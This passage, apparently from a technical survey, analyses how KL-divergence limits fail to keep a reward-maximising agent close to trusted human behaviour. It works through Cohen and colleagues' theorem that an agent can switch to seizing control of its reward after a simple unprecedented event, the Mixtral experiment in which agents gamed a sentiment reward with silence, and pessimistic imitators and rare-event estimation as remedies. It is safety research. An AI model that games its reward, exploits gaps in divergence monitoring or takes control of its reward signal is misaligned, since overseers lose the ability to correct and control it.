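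The theorem shows that once an unprecedented event happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible expected reward while its total divergence from the imitation stays limited. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward, not on how safely the trusted people behaved or how long the agent keeps acting.

In symbols, let $U$ be the function that scores histories between 0 and 1, and let $V^*$ be the best expected score, with $\xi$ also predicting the environment. Then for any $v$ below $V^*$ there is a policy $\pi$ that scores more than $v$ and satisfies

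$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d,$$

where $d$ is a constant and the factor $\ln 2$ converts bits to nats. (The paper's own statement divides by $\log 2$, which is looser than what its proof gives.) The divergence is the total over all remaining steps, for whichever observations make it largest.

The proof pairs each hypothesis $\nu$ with a twin program $\nu'$, which copies $\nu$ until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy that scores more than $v$ and follows it. Besides the code of $\nu$, the twin needs instructions for recognising $E$, computing the score and deciding when to stop searching. These take at most $\Delta$ extra bits, so the twin's initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.

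Until $E$ happens, $\nu$ and its twin make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and no amount of data changes their ratio. Every hypothesis has such a twin, and the weights of all hypotheses add up to one. At the moment $E$ happens, the twins together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. From then on they all follow the same high-scoring policy $\pi^*$, so for any sequence of future actions

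$$\xi(a_{t:m}\mid h)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a_{t:m}\mid h).$$

The log-ratio never exceeds $\Delta\ln2$, so its average doesn't either. The algebra is the same as when a designer mixes in a floor, with $\varepsilon=2^{-\Delta}$ and the reward-maximising policy as the broad distribution. Here the prior provides the floor, whereas count-based smoothing rules spread theirs without regard to simplicity.

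The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ can be kept small even though the probability of the whole history so far is a tiny number with many digits, because $v$ can be any value below the optimum and can therefore be chosen to make the product a round number. For example, if $\xi(h)$ is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, writing down the exponent takes about 30 bits, including a marker for where it ends, and 10 more bits bring $v$ to within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. Together, these add about 28 nats.

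Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. Even so, 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats. A total limit of 10 or 20 nats would be far below that, and the theorem does not show that such a limit fails. But the agent adds this divergence only once, so over a million further actions it averages less than 0.0006 nats per action, which a designer who monitors divergence per step would probably overlook.

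The agent can also delay the switch if its reward doesn't depend on acting quickly. It can copy the imitation exactly, which adds no KL divergence, until a simple unprecedented event happens.

None of this makes the high-scoring policy dangerous by itself. Cohen and colleagues add the premise that permanently securing near-maximal reward may require taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. If the agent's observations include its rewards, $K(U)$ is small because "add up the rewards" is a very short program.

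### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data improves the imitation in familiar situations, but it matters to the theorem only because, as more simple events occur, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes more bits to describe. To show how slowly this changes, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in your past month with the simplest new event in your second month of life.

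They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "step $T$ has arrived", which is always unprecedented when it happens and takes about $K(T)$ bits to describe. However much time has passed, some later $T$ has a very short description, such as "a one followed by a hundred zeros".

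That step may come long after the agent has stopped running, but other simple events occur sooner. The number of steps reaches the next power of two by the time it has doubled, and that step can be described by its exponent alone. Going from a million steps of data to a trillion raises the exponent from about 20 to about 40, which takes a bit or two more to describe, so this part of the bound rises by only about one nat.

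Clock times are mathematically convenient, but there is little reason to expect a real network to treat step 2⁴⁰ as special. Cohen and colleagues see a practical counterpart in self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

### Close to the model, far from the people

Bayesian training makes KL(trusted‖imitation) small, and the limit on the agent makes KL(agent‖imitation) small. The designer wants KL(agent‖trusted) to be small, but small values of the other two don't guarantee this because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

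The first row below gives numbers for the counterexample from Cohen and colleagues, a yes-or-no action that the trusted policy never takes. The second row shows that the gap remains large even if the trusted policy does take the action, but very rarely.

| Probability: trusted, imitation, agent | KL(trusted‖imitation), nats | KL(agent‖imitation), nats | KL(agent‖trusted), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
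| 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | infinite |
| 10⁻¹², 0.001, 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 13.1 |

The imitation in the second row looks excellent by the usual training measure because the trusted policy almost never takes the action that the imitation gets wrong.

### A teacher that stops talking

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. They used the base model, which was trained only to predict text. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's replies. A sentiment classifier scores how positive each reply is, from 0 to 1, and that score is the agent's reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens.

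Mixtral is also the reference model. At each token, the agent's network blends its own distribution with Mixtral's, in a proportion that holds the KL divergence to a chosen share of the conversation's remaining limit. Three agents were trained with a total limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, but one of the four was discarded because it had not learned to earn much reward.

The agents drifted towards sending empty messages. When the student's reply is also empty, the classifier rates it as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. An agent with a limit of 20 nats used much of it on the first few empty messages. Once the transcript contained a run of silence, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies, and so more rewards, into 256 tokens.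 With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used almost all of it trying to establish the silence and succeeded only some of the time.

They then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total limits, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty messages stayed about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with a limit of 20 nats, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

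GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better teacher and the more complex or unpredictable one. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimized agent won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

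Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced Mixtral's training data, though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

That is a guess about human conversations, and the figure of 22,000 applies to an agent that is always silent. An agent that is silent in half its conversations could stay within 10 nats of the human process even if people were silent in only one of every two billion conversations. The 10-nat agents succeeded only partly, so the argument is weaker for them than for an agent that is always silent.

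### How much carries over to real networks

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can add KL divergence once to move a language model into a simple pattern, then stay there while adding little more. Silence added little KL divergence because it is simple, not because it earned a high reward. Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple. The sentiment classifier is a neural network that would take many millions of bits to write out, which makes $K(U)$ so large that the theorem's bound is useless here.

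A more basic objection is that no real network performs Solomonoff induction. The mixture contains every twin by construction, but training may leave nothing like a twin in a network. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone who is making machine learning more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximately favour short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites more recent research on the same bias. But the proof needs a lasting share of credence in "behave normally until $E$, then do something else", which is a stronger condition than a preference for simple functions.

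Later work on newer models bears only on the practical claim, not on the theorem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score highly with a judge based on Qwen3-14B, using five KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. Penalties in that range therefore didn't help, but a tight limit on total divergence might have had a different effect.

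Practice has also changed since Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were KL-regularised. *DAPO* (2025), a published recipe for training models to reason, drops the KL term on the grounds that such models have to move far from where they started. It removes one source of faulty reward by rewarding correct final answers instead of using a learned reward model, but without the KL term, nothing keeps the model near its reference.

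### From actions to outcomes

The twin argument doesn't depend on the predicted symbols being actions, so it should also apply to a reference model that predicts outcomes. The extension below is an inference, except for one step that Ebtekar and Cohen have proved in a related form.

Suppose the reference model is a mixture of programs that each predict how the world unfolds under the baseline. For each program, we can construct a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, then predicts what would happen if a reward-maximising agent took over. If the original program already simulates how the world responds to actions, the twin can reuse that simulation, and the extra length is again about $\Delta$ bits. If the program only describes the baseline's outcomes, with no place to insert an agent, the twin needs more code.

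The twins keep their share of the weight for the same reason as before. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a version of this for models of an agent's environment, using variant programs that agree with the originals until a simple new event and then predict the worst possible reward forever. The share of the weight these variants keep depends on how simple the event is, not on how much data came before it.

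One difference from actions is that the twins no longer all predict the same thing, because each simulates the agent in a different world. Only the twin of the true hypothesis is sure to give the agent's real outcome distribution. If the true hypothesis has weight $w$ when $E$ happens, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\;\le\;\Delta\ln2+\ln\frac1w .$$

The additional term is 0.7 nats when $w$ is one half. The bound also holds for any summary of the outcome, by the data-processing inequality.

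In such a model, the KL penalty for an unprecedented outcome depends on the length of its description. If "after the first flood warning, the dam fails" takes 20 extra bits, making this happen adds at most about 14 nats to the agent's penalty, plus the small term for $w$. A new medicine whose formula takes 500 bits to write down would add about 350 nats, if the outcome records the formula. An optimizer would therefore favour changes that are easy to describe, including many disasters.

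In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, because text that looks normal token by token may look strange when summarized. This can't help if the same reference model supplies the probabilities for both the text and its summary, since a summary never has a higher KL divergence than the full text. It could help if the designer trains a separate model on the summaries. For example, the designer could count how many of a million real conversations contain a teacher who never speaks.

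### Total variation does worse

Cohen and colleagues prove that, despite these failures, limiting KL divergence is better than limiting total variation distance. Under a total variation limit, the best agent raises the probability of only the actions with the highest expected reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has raised the probability of an action that isn't optimal. Moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would raise the agent's expected reward without increasing the total variation distance, so it wasn't the best agent within the limit.

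The table shows how this affects a single choice between three actions. The total variation limit is 0.01, and the KL limit is 0.22 nats, equal to the KL divergence of the agent in the total variation column.

| Action | Reward | Trusted policy | Best agent, total variation limit | Best agent, KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
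| Exploit | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 10⁻¹¹ |

With the KL limit, the agent mostly does more of what trusted people already do fairly often, but with the total variation limit, it uses the exploit as much as the limit allows. A chi-squared limit would deter the exploit even more strongly than the KL limit.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues keep the KL divergence and change the reference. They use the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, described earlier, which gives each action its lowest plausible probability and uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator. To decide which hypotheses are plausible, it ranks them by weight and keeps a top set $\mathcal M_\alpha$, made up of each hypothesis whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The probability of an action is then

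$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\alpha(h)}\nu(a\mid h).$$

Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.999 predicts that the demonstrator never presses a certain button, and one with weight 0.001 predicts that the demonstrator always does. The ordinary mixture gives pressing a probability of 0.001, so pressing adds only 6.9 nats to an agent's KL divergence. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, both hypotheses are in the top set. Pressing and not pressing then both get probability zero, so the imitator has to ask the demonstrator, and a single answer shows which hypothesis is correct.

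The guarantee follows from the minimum. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true hypothesis's initial weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis always stays in the top set. In that case $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{trusted}).$$

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic model is also within 10 nats of the trusted people's policy. The twins don't weaken this bound, because adding a hypothesis to the set cannot raise the minimum. Anything the trusted policy would never do also stays impossible under the pessimistic model.

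The drawback is that someone has to answer the queries. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities is finite, so queries become rare but may never stop. For example, a query probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ would satisfy this bound and lead to about 6,600 queries in the first million steps.

In a toy test, a demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator considered about half a million possible demonstrators. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times in 32,768 steps, on average over 20 runs, and no client left. The theorem's bound on the sum of cubes for these settings is about 10⁵⁰, so the proof explains little of this performance.

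They also bound the divergence between whole histories, including observations, when the imitator acts in place of the demonstrator. This covers outcomes as well as actions if the environment responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound grows as $t^{2/3}$, so the divergence per step goes to zero, although the total can keep growing. Another theorem shows that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. But with the toy example's settings, this guarantee is informative only for events with a probability below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$.

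All these results assume that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses. The designer also has to set $\alpha$ below a fraction of that hypothesis's initial weight, which nobody knows. The guarantee fails if $\alpha$ is too high, but the imitator asks for help constantly if it is too low.

### Pessimism about outcomes

One could build a pessimistic outcome model in the same way, by giving each outcome the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the baseline world gives it. The proof of the guarantee carries over unchanged. But an imitator can hand a choice to a person, which isn't possible for events that no one chooses, such as the weather. Wherever the hypotheses disagree about things the agent doesn't control, the model's probabilities sum to less than one and the penalty rises. If they sum to 0.99 at each step, an agent that copies the baseline perfectly receives a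 penalty of at least 10 nats over 1,000 steps.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, avoid this by considering only harm. They block a proposed action if the highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis in the top set exceeds a threshold. With high probability, that highest value is at least the true probability of harm. The designer doesn't have to write a rule for what counts as harm, but does need data that carry information about it. A divergence penalty was meant to make such data unnecessary.

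The guardrail was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the harm probability over all hypotheses.

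Another approach applies pessimism to the reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that plans for the worst of its most likely world models, taking enough of them to cover, say, 95 per cent of its credence. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an unprecedented event from a chosen class.

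Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar result more simply. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$. After a simple new event $E$, variant programs that predict $-L$ forever still have some weight, which lowers the expected reward. A mentor takes over whenever the expected reward is $-1$ or below. The remaining weight on such programs weakens a KL limit, but in this setting it makes the agent cautious. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$ for some constant $C$, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor has.

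Each extra bit of complexity in the events to guard against doubles both the required $L$ and the bound on how often the agent will hand over control for safety. The agent might also build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor may then be unable to stop that successor.

### No practical version yet

Nobody has a tractable way to compute the pessimistic imitator for a model of Mixtral's size, and the 2026 agent is not computable either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the imitator's top set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. If every network in the ensemble has learned the same mistake, the minimum over the ensemble contains it too.

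There are simpler ways to decide when to ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks when a situation is unlike its past experience. Under standard assumptions from online learning, it does nearly as well as its mentor while needing less and less help, even though some errors are irreparable. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested a simpler signal in the video game CoinRun, where the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely, but it often started asking only after it had made a mistake. An agent can be confident in a situation it has never seen, so uncertainty about its own action is a poor substitute for disagreement among hypotheses.

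Even a perfect version would limit what the agent can achieve. One reader in the forum discussion objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another thought that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar behaviour, and might reward a cure for malaria reached through steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues partly accept these objections and aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" without being catastrophic. The agent can still combine actions the demonstrators might plausibly take into a better plan than theirs, but if the cure needs a step that some plausible model of them rules out, the agent has to ask for help.

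## Measuring a rare outcome's reference probability by directed simulation

A designer who can query the reference model can measure the probability it assigns to a specific outcome without waiting for that outcome to occur by chance. The $\ln N$ ceiling on certified divergence applies to samples drawn from the reference world without steering. With a simulator or a neural model, the designer can steer runs towards the outcome and calculate how much the steering changed each run's probability.

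Directed simulation gives an estimate of $Q(A)$, the reference probability of the rare outcome $A$, and counting how often the agent causes $A$ gives an estimate of $P(A)$. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ is a lower bound on KL(P‖Q). This bound depends on the logarithm of $Q(A)$, so an estimate of $Q(A)$ that is wrong by a factor of two changes the bound by at most 0.7 nats.

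### Tilting the simulator

In importance sampling for rare events, the designer simulates an altered process $Q'$ that produces $A$ often, then reweights each run:

$$Q(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q'}\Big[\frac{Q(x)}{Q'(x)}\,\mathbf 1_A(x)\Big].$$

Suppose a valley floods if at least 15 of the 30 days in a month are stormy. In the reference simulator, each day is stormy with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so a flood happens about once in 28 million months. The designer raises the daily probability to 0.5, and 57 per cent of the simulated months flood. To correct for the change, the designer multiplies each month's weight by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for every stormy day and by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for every calm day.

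| Stormy days | Share of tilted months | Weight of each month | Contribution to $Q(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.144 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.19 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 16 | 0.135 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.33 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 17 or more | 0.292 | at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.03 × 10⁻⁸ |

The contributions add up to about 3.56 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 tilted months, the standard error is about 2 per cent of that total. Plain simulation would need about 60 billion months to be as precise. If an agent causes floods with probability 0.9, the divergence is at least 15.1 nats, but with 10,000 plain runs we could never certify more than about 9.2 nats.

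A designer can tilt the simulation too far. If each day is stormy with probability 0.9, practically every simulated month floods, but a typical one has 27 stormy days, while nearly all floods in the reference world come from months with 15 or 16. An estimate from 10,000 such runs would usually be thousands of times too low. The $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis predicts this when the divergence is measured from the reference's flooded months to the tilted simulation. That divergence is 1.6 nats for a daily probability of 0.5, 16.7 for 0.9, and 17.2 with no tilt.

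### Reaching the outcome in stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a formula for the weights. The designer picks a score $s$ that measures progress towards the outcome and a series of levels $L_1<\dots<L_K$, the last of which is the outcome itself. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the identity behind the method, where $L_0$ is minus infinity:

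$$Q(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}Q\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

For example, suppose a dam breaks when the water rises 6 metres above normal. The designer simulates 1,000 runs, and 120 of them reach 1 metre. The designer discards the rest, copies the 120 until there are 1,000 again, and lets each copy continue with fresh randomness. Of these, 100 reach 2 metres. If the counts at the next four marks are 90, 110, 80 and 100, the estimate is

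$$0.12\times0.10\times0.09\times0.11\times0.08\times0.10\approx 9.5\times10^{-7}.$$

The standard error would be about 23 per cent if the stages were independent, but it is somewhat higher because the copies share part of their history. Plain simulation would need about 19 million runs to reach a 23 per cent error. An error of that size in the probability changes the penalty by only about 0.2 nats.

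Some simulators draw all their randomness at the start, so copies would repeat one another. In that case, the designer changes each copy's inputs slightly at random and rejects any change that takes the copy below the level it has reached.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Both methods are decades old, but language models are harder to steer than reservoirs because it is often unclear which inputs lead to a given output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a test in which they knew the right answers. They fed random text to models with one, two and four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They drew the text from eight sources, such as random hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code, sampling each token independently.

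The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per source. The targets were up to 256 tokens per source with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, too few for plain sampling to produce most targets even once.

They tried two versions of importance sampling. The token-by-token version uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more common at each position separately. The random-walk version changes one token at a time but scores the whole input, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. It samples inputs from

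$$Q'(x)\;\propto\;Q(x)\,e^{s(x)/T},$$

where $s(x)$ is the target's score and $T$ is a temperature. This is the formula for the optimal agent under a KL penalty, with $s$ as the reward and $T$ as the price of divergence. In effect, the designer measures how rare an outcome is by building an agent that seeks it.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, works from sampled inputs without searching for ones that produce the target. One version records the model's activations just before the output layer, splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

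The table gives the root-mean-square error in the log probability in nats, so it shows directly how far off a penalty could be.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every target | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Bell curve | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Recombined activations | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

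Importance sampling did best, and the random walk held up better in the larger model, where tokens interact more. Even the best method was only about a nat better than a well-chosen constant. Recombination improved with more samples but levelled off at a lower accuracy than importance sampling, because the two parts of the activations aren't independent.

Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with SHA-256, a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search can't feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

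### Estimates of zero

Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. The formula adds a constant, which turned estimates of zero into small positive numbers. A designer could not do this in practice, because the true probabilities are what the designer is trying to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the test in July 2026 without the rescaling. They evaluated the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and can be adjusted to penalize underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. They also added a splitting method that works on the model's activations and scores each sample by the gap between the target token and the strongest other token. At each stage it keeps the top 40 per cent of 2,000 samples, so it takes about 23 stages to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

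The table gives the average loss for models with one, two and four layers, in that order.

| Method | Both errors cost the same | Underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| Splitting on activations | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |

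Importance sampling fell from first place to last because it often found no input that produced the target and so returned zero. Splitting did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, though the result was nearly a tie for two-layer models. Recombination did best when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the earlier recombination code, which improved the method's results.

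Splitting's advantage over recombination is uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so even its "true" probability is uncertain by nearly half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest targets, splitting no longer beat recombination consistently under equal costs. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long to run.

Another weakness of the splitting method is that it explores a distribution fitted to the model's activations instead of the real activations. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. On 12 targets from hexadecimal strings, one of their estimates was at least a thousand times too low, compared with 11 when they used a bell curve. The estimate therefore still depends partly on the assumed shape of the tail.

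Parulekar and Liu worry most about underestimates because the rare outputs they consider are failures of the model being tested. A divergence penalty instead uses the outcome's probability under the reference, and overestimating it is dangerous because that makes the penalty too low. But if the designer uses $Q(A)$ to check what a KL limit permits, underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make the limit look stricter than it is.

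Both studies cover single tokens and models far smaller than any likely reference model. Parulekar and Liu describe newer work on whole responses. Angell and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations so that it often gives harmful answers, then reweight those answers to match the original model's probabilities. Dorman and colleagues (2026) use a random walk over complete texts.

### Forecasting from a small test set

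A rare outcome may be fairly likely from a few starting situations and almost impossible from all the others. A small test set will probably miss those few, and Jones and colleagues use their extreme-value forecasts to predict how bad they are. Let $p_n$ be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They find that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-c},$$

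and they fit $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above $e^{-10}$ (1 in 22,000) of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $e^{-8}$ (1 in 3,000). As $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000, $-\ln p_n$ falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8. If it falls by another fifth with every further tenfold increase in $n$, it is about 5.1 when $n$ is 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful answer about 0.6 per cent of the time.

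When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72 per cent. For other quantities, the table compares the average absolute error of their method with that of a log-normal fit. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

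| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries that often draw out a harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 0.8 to 1.3 orders of magnitude in the estimated probability changes the penalty by about 2 to 3 nats. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. This assumption suits a reference world, which by definition goes on as before, but not an agent that seeks out unusual situations.

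### Better tilts

The storm example was easy because a single number controlled the tilt. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators driven by thousands of normally distributed random inputs. The standard method finds the most likely combination of inputs that causes the event and centres the simulation on it.

Li and colleagues prove that as the variance $\varepsilon$ of the inputs shrinks and the event becomes rarer, the relative error of this method grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. Under the reference, runs in which the event occurs concentrate in a narrow band just past the event's boundary. The tilted runs spread far beyond that band on both sides, so only a share of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ contributes much to the estimate. The number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$. Since $\ln(1/Q(A))$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$,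 the number of runs grows only as the square root of $\ln(1/Q(A))$, and going from a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to one of 10⁻⁴⁰ roughly doubles it.

Two changes improve this estimate. The first keeps the tilt but adds a control variate, which is the same estimate for an event with a parabolic boundary, whose average can be calculated exactly. This stops the relative error from growing as the event becomes rarer. The second reshapes the tilted distribution to match the narrow band and the curve of the boundary, and puts a few runs on the near side in case the parabola is wrong there. With this change, the relative error shrinks as the event becomes rarer. The proofs don't cover extreme inputs.

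Li and colleagues tested the methods on a simulation of water waves with 2,000 random inputs, where the event was an unusually high wave. The table gives the relative standard error, in per cent, with 10,000 runs. The last column is for a blend of the two tilts, which they added because the reshaped tilt did worse than the standard one for events that were not very rare.

| Probability of the wave | Standard tilt | With control variate | Reshaped tilt | Blend with control variate |
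|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 14 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The standard tilt is accurate enough for a penalty, since a 14 per cent error in the probability changes its log by only about 0.14 nats. Its assumptions are a bigger concern. It needs a simulator with gradients, a smooth boundary and one route to the event that is much more likely than any other. Without such a route, tilting can do worse than plain simulation. Li and colleagues leave the case of several equally likely routes to future work. In the wave simulation, they found other routes to the same high wave, all less likely than the main one.

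### Missed routes and unnamed outcomes

Suppose the valley can also flood because a landslide blocks the river, which happens once in a million months whatever the weather. The true flood probability is then about 1.04 × 10⁻⁶. But the designer tilted only the storms, so 99 per cent of batches of 10,000 tilted months contain no landslide. Those batches give an estimate of about 3.56 × 10⁻⁸, which is 29 times too low, with a reported error of only 2 per cent. For an agent that causes floods with probability 0.9, this underestimate makes the penalty 3 nats too high.

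Splitting can miss the landslide in the same way. If the score counts stormy days, splitting discards months with few storms, including those in which a landslide would have caused the flood. The designer can divide the runs among several tilts, one for each known route, and leave some runs untilted. If a tenth of the runs are untilted and the weights account for the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents a few enormous weights from dominating the estimate, but the estimate can still miss a route that is too rare to appear in the untilted runs.

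The designer also has to name the outcome before measuring it, but an agent that optimizes a reward may cause one that nobody listed. The designer can partly fix this by first running the agent in a simulator to see which outcomes it causes, then measuring how likely those are in the reference world. The test is still fair, because the designer picks the outcome before looking at the new reference runs. But it covers only outcomes that appeared in the agent's trial runs, and further training may lead the agent to others. The result also depends on how broadly the designer describes the outcome.

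Even a perfect measurement gives only the reference model's probability, which may differ from the world's. In the storm simulator, every day has the same chance of a storm. Suppose that in the real valley, one month in a thousand is exceptionally wet and has a daily storm probability of 0.25. The average number of storms hardly changes, and 30 years of records would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing no such month. But the flood probability rises from 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the penalty for the same agent falls from 15.1 nats to 11.2. Ten thousand tilted runs would measure the simulator's flood probability to within about 0.02 nats, but the penalty would still be too high by 3.9 nats because the simulator leaves out the wet months.

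## Occupancy penalties in trained agents

Directed simulation measures one named outcome at a time, but training an agent requires a penalty on everything the agent does, recomputed whenever its behaviour changes. The closest working version of such an outcome-level penalty is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), by Laidlaw and colleagues. It penalizes the divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state-action pair.

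### The algorithm

Write $\mu$ for the agent's occupancy measure, $\mu_0$ for the reference policy's, and $\tilde R$ for the reward the designer wrote. Each round of training has five steps:

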